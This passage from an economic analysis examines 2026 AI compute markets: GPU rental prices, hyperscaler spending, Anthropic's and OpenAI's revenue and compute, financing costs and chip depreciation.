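SpaceX's price cut is also less dramatic than it sounds. Its small customers had been paying about $15 when large ones paid $10 to $12, and the cut removed that premium. The new price is close to the market rate for Blackwell chips. Part of the H200 discount is normal, because customers pay less per hour when they commit for longer. In August Ornn priced a one-year H200 contract at 80% of the one-month rate, and SpaceX's offer was 77% of the going rate.

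Prices for multi-year contracts seem to be weakening. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, writes that they are falling and that some developers are reselling capacity they booked but can't fill between training runs. One of the sellers is a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, which anyone signing for several years has to consider. A customer can therefore pay a high price for chips this month but refuse to pay the same price for 2028.

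Elon Musk and Gavin Baker, an early investor in Nvidia, offer another explanation in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Musk said that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for those with ordinary networks and fewer than 5,000 chips. Baker said that companies looking for at least 1,024 chips couldn't find enough even when they offered more than November's prices. Both men profit from high rents, but their account fits SpaceX's cuts, which applied only to small clusters. If they're right, a smaller lab can now pay less to rent machines for running its models, while frontier training remains expensive.

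Price indices for the same chip can differ because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The first gives more weight to large deals, which tend to get discounts, and the second counts 36 listings from 34 providers. The index of completed rentals had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it was about $2.62 in mid-September, compared with Ornn's price of $3.28 nine days before that. Either H100 rents fell by a fifth in nine days or the two indices cover different deals. Weekly changes of a few per cent are therefore poor evidence of a shortage or a glut.

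### Whether earnings pay for the next round

For a lead in compute to compound, the income from using compute has to pay for more of it. The hyperscalers could spend so much so early largely because they had profits from search, advertising, shopping and software, an advantage that AI did not create.

Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, and by May 2026 it was taking up most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on operations and investment than they took in. For example, a company that earns 100 and invests 90 can fund its investment from earnings. If its investment grows by 70% and its earnings by 20%, a year later it invests 153 and earns 120, and it has to get the other 33 from savings, lenders or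 shareholders.

Anthropic provides the best evidence that an AI company can pay for its compute from sales. In 2025 its revenue was $4.5 billion, less than the $6.8 billion it spent on cloud compute alone, so investors paid for all its growth. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales times twelve) then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reached nearly $45 billion by May. Its compute spending doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to a reported $6 billion in the second, or $24 billion a year. For the first time, Anthropic's sales could cover its compute bill with plenty left over.

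Anthropic could not necessarily expand on its revenue alone. That revenue also has to cover staff and the share of sales that goes to cloud companies, which was $360 million, or 8% of revenue, in 2025. Lenders financed its $50 billion infrastructure project before the jump in sales, and the company later sold shares to the public. By late November the shares were trading below their initial price. Anthropic's revenue could help it raise money even when it wasn't enough to pay for everything.

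Labs' revenues are hard to compare because labs record sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records the whole $100 and counts Amazon's share as a cost. Before 2026, when a customer spent $100 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI recorded only the $20 Microsoft paid it. A renegotiation in April 2026 ended that payment, so OpenAI no longer gets money for compute from Microsoft's sales.

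The largest plans go well beyond what labs earn. OpenAI has forecast internally that it will have low double-digit gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Growing from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $500 billion at Huang's price, ten times the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Cloud companies would have to raise most of the money and recover it from OpenAI's rent over several years. Nvidia is also exposed, as it has disclosed that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one AI developer renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this developer was almost certainly OpenAI.

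Prices also moved against the labs in autumn. Between late August and late November, rents for the B200 rose 48% while Anthropic's prices per token fell 49%, according to Parekh's figures. A lab renting at the new price would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Labs on old contracts avoided the rise in rents, and better software also helps, but growing use may not bring in more money. Across the industry, paid token use rose 79% in November and the average price fell 39%, so customers spent only 8% more, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending had grown 40% in October.

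Companies that own compute differ more clearly in their borrowing costs than in their technology. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% on debt backed by contracts with creditworthy customers, while buyers of its ordinary bonds have demanded 15% to 16%. Suppose an owner borrows the whole $50 million for a megawatt and repays it in equal instalments over five years. It would pay about $12.2 million a year at 7% and about $14.9 million at 15%. Nscale's average contract, at $13.5 million, would cover the payments at 7% but not at 15%. The comparison ignores running costs and the fact that buildings outlast chips.

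This favours whoever is already established. A cloud company gets the low rate because its tenant has a good credit rating, so an unproven lab looks like a worse customer even if it offers the same rent. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* lists heavy debt among the risks these smaller cloud companies have taken. If some fail, hyperscalers could buy their data centres, and ownership of compute would become more concentrated even as renting it got cheaper.

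### How long a chip keeps earning

Whether any of this is profitable depends on how quickly chips lose value. A company that spends $60 billion on chips and spreads the expense over six years reports $10 billion a year. If the chips are worthless after three years, the true cost is $20 billion a year and the company has been overstating its profits. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bets on share prices falling, accused large technology companies of doing this.

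Rents for old chips in 2026 are evidence against his view. In September, four years after the H100's release, renting one cost more than it had a month earlier. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the median asking price of a refurbished server with eight H100s at 76% of the price of a new one. But these are prices during a shortage, and nobody knows how well they would hold up if supply caught up with demand.

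Ornn's prices for contracts of different lengths imply how much a customer who signs a five-year contract today pays for the fourth and fifth years, as a share of the current monthly rate.

| Chip | Rent in years four and five, as a share of today's | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 47% | 17% |
| H200 | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 31% | 25% |
| B300 | 43% | 19% |

The implied fall for the B200 is close to the 30% that Albrecht assumed for AI hardware. Ornn's analysts expect the A100 to keep most of its rental price until it is 11 years old, possibly because much of its fall in value has already happened. The analysts produce these prices themselves, and no one has promised to trade at them. Ornn earns money from a market in computing power, so it benefits if people think old chips stay valuable.

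On these figures, the newest chips could fall the most in price, so the owner that buys the most during a shortage takes the largest loss when it ends. Early buyers can still make large profits. Hashrate Index gives an asking price of about $68,000 per chip for a new B300 server. A chip rented out continuously at $10.85 an hour would earn that back in less than nine months, before the costs of the building and electricity.

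Labs that rent chips can leave this risk with the owner. When Anthropic did not renew its rental of 50,000 H200s, it left SpaceX to find another customer for chips that would bring in about $2.2 billion a year at the new asking price. A lab on a short contract can keep moving to better chips while the owner keeps the old ones, but it pays much higher rent.

### Whether the leaders have stayed the same

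OpenAI's compute shrank relative to Anthropic's during 2025, whereas it should have grown if a lead in compute compounded strongly within the top group. At the end of 2024 OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic's 209,000, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. A year later the ratio was about 1.5 to 1. The 2024 estimates come from different methods, and OpenAI's cloud bill would put its compute that year at 506,000, or 2.4 times Anthropic's, but Anthropic gained ground on either figure. Both labs' compute grew faster than the world's total. Anthropic's cloud spending also rose from 37% of OpenAI's in 2024 to 42% in 2025.

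A company's rank in compute doesn't closely match its rank in models either. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023 but lost it within about a year, even though OpenAI was quadrupling its compute. Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents. xAI climbed into the top three in 17 months, and by 2026 it was renting one of its main data centres to a competitor. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented but was still spending heavily to catch up.

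The group of leading labs has changed less than their order. But Epoch AI tracks the five labs with the most compute today, so its figures leave out any that were close in 2023 and have since fallen behind. Two or three yearly readings are also too few to distinguish a lasting advantage from a temporary one. In the latest figures, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their compute grew at those rates from the end of 2025, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in spring 2027.
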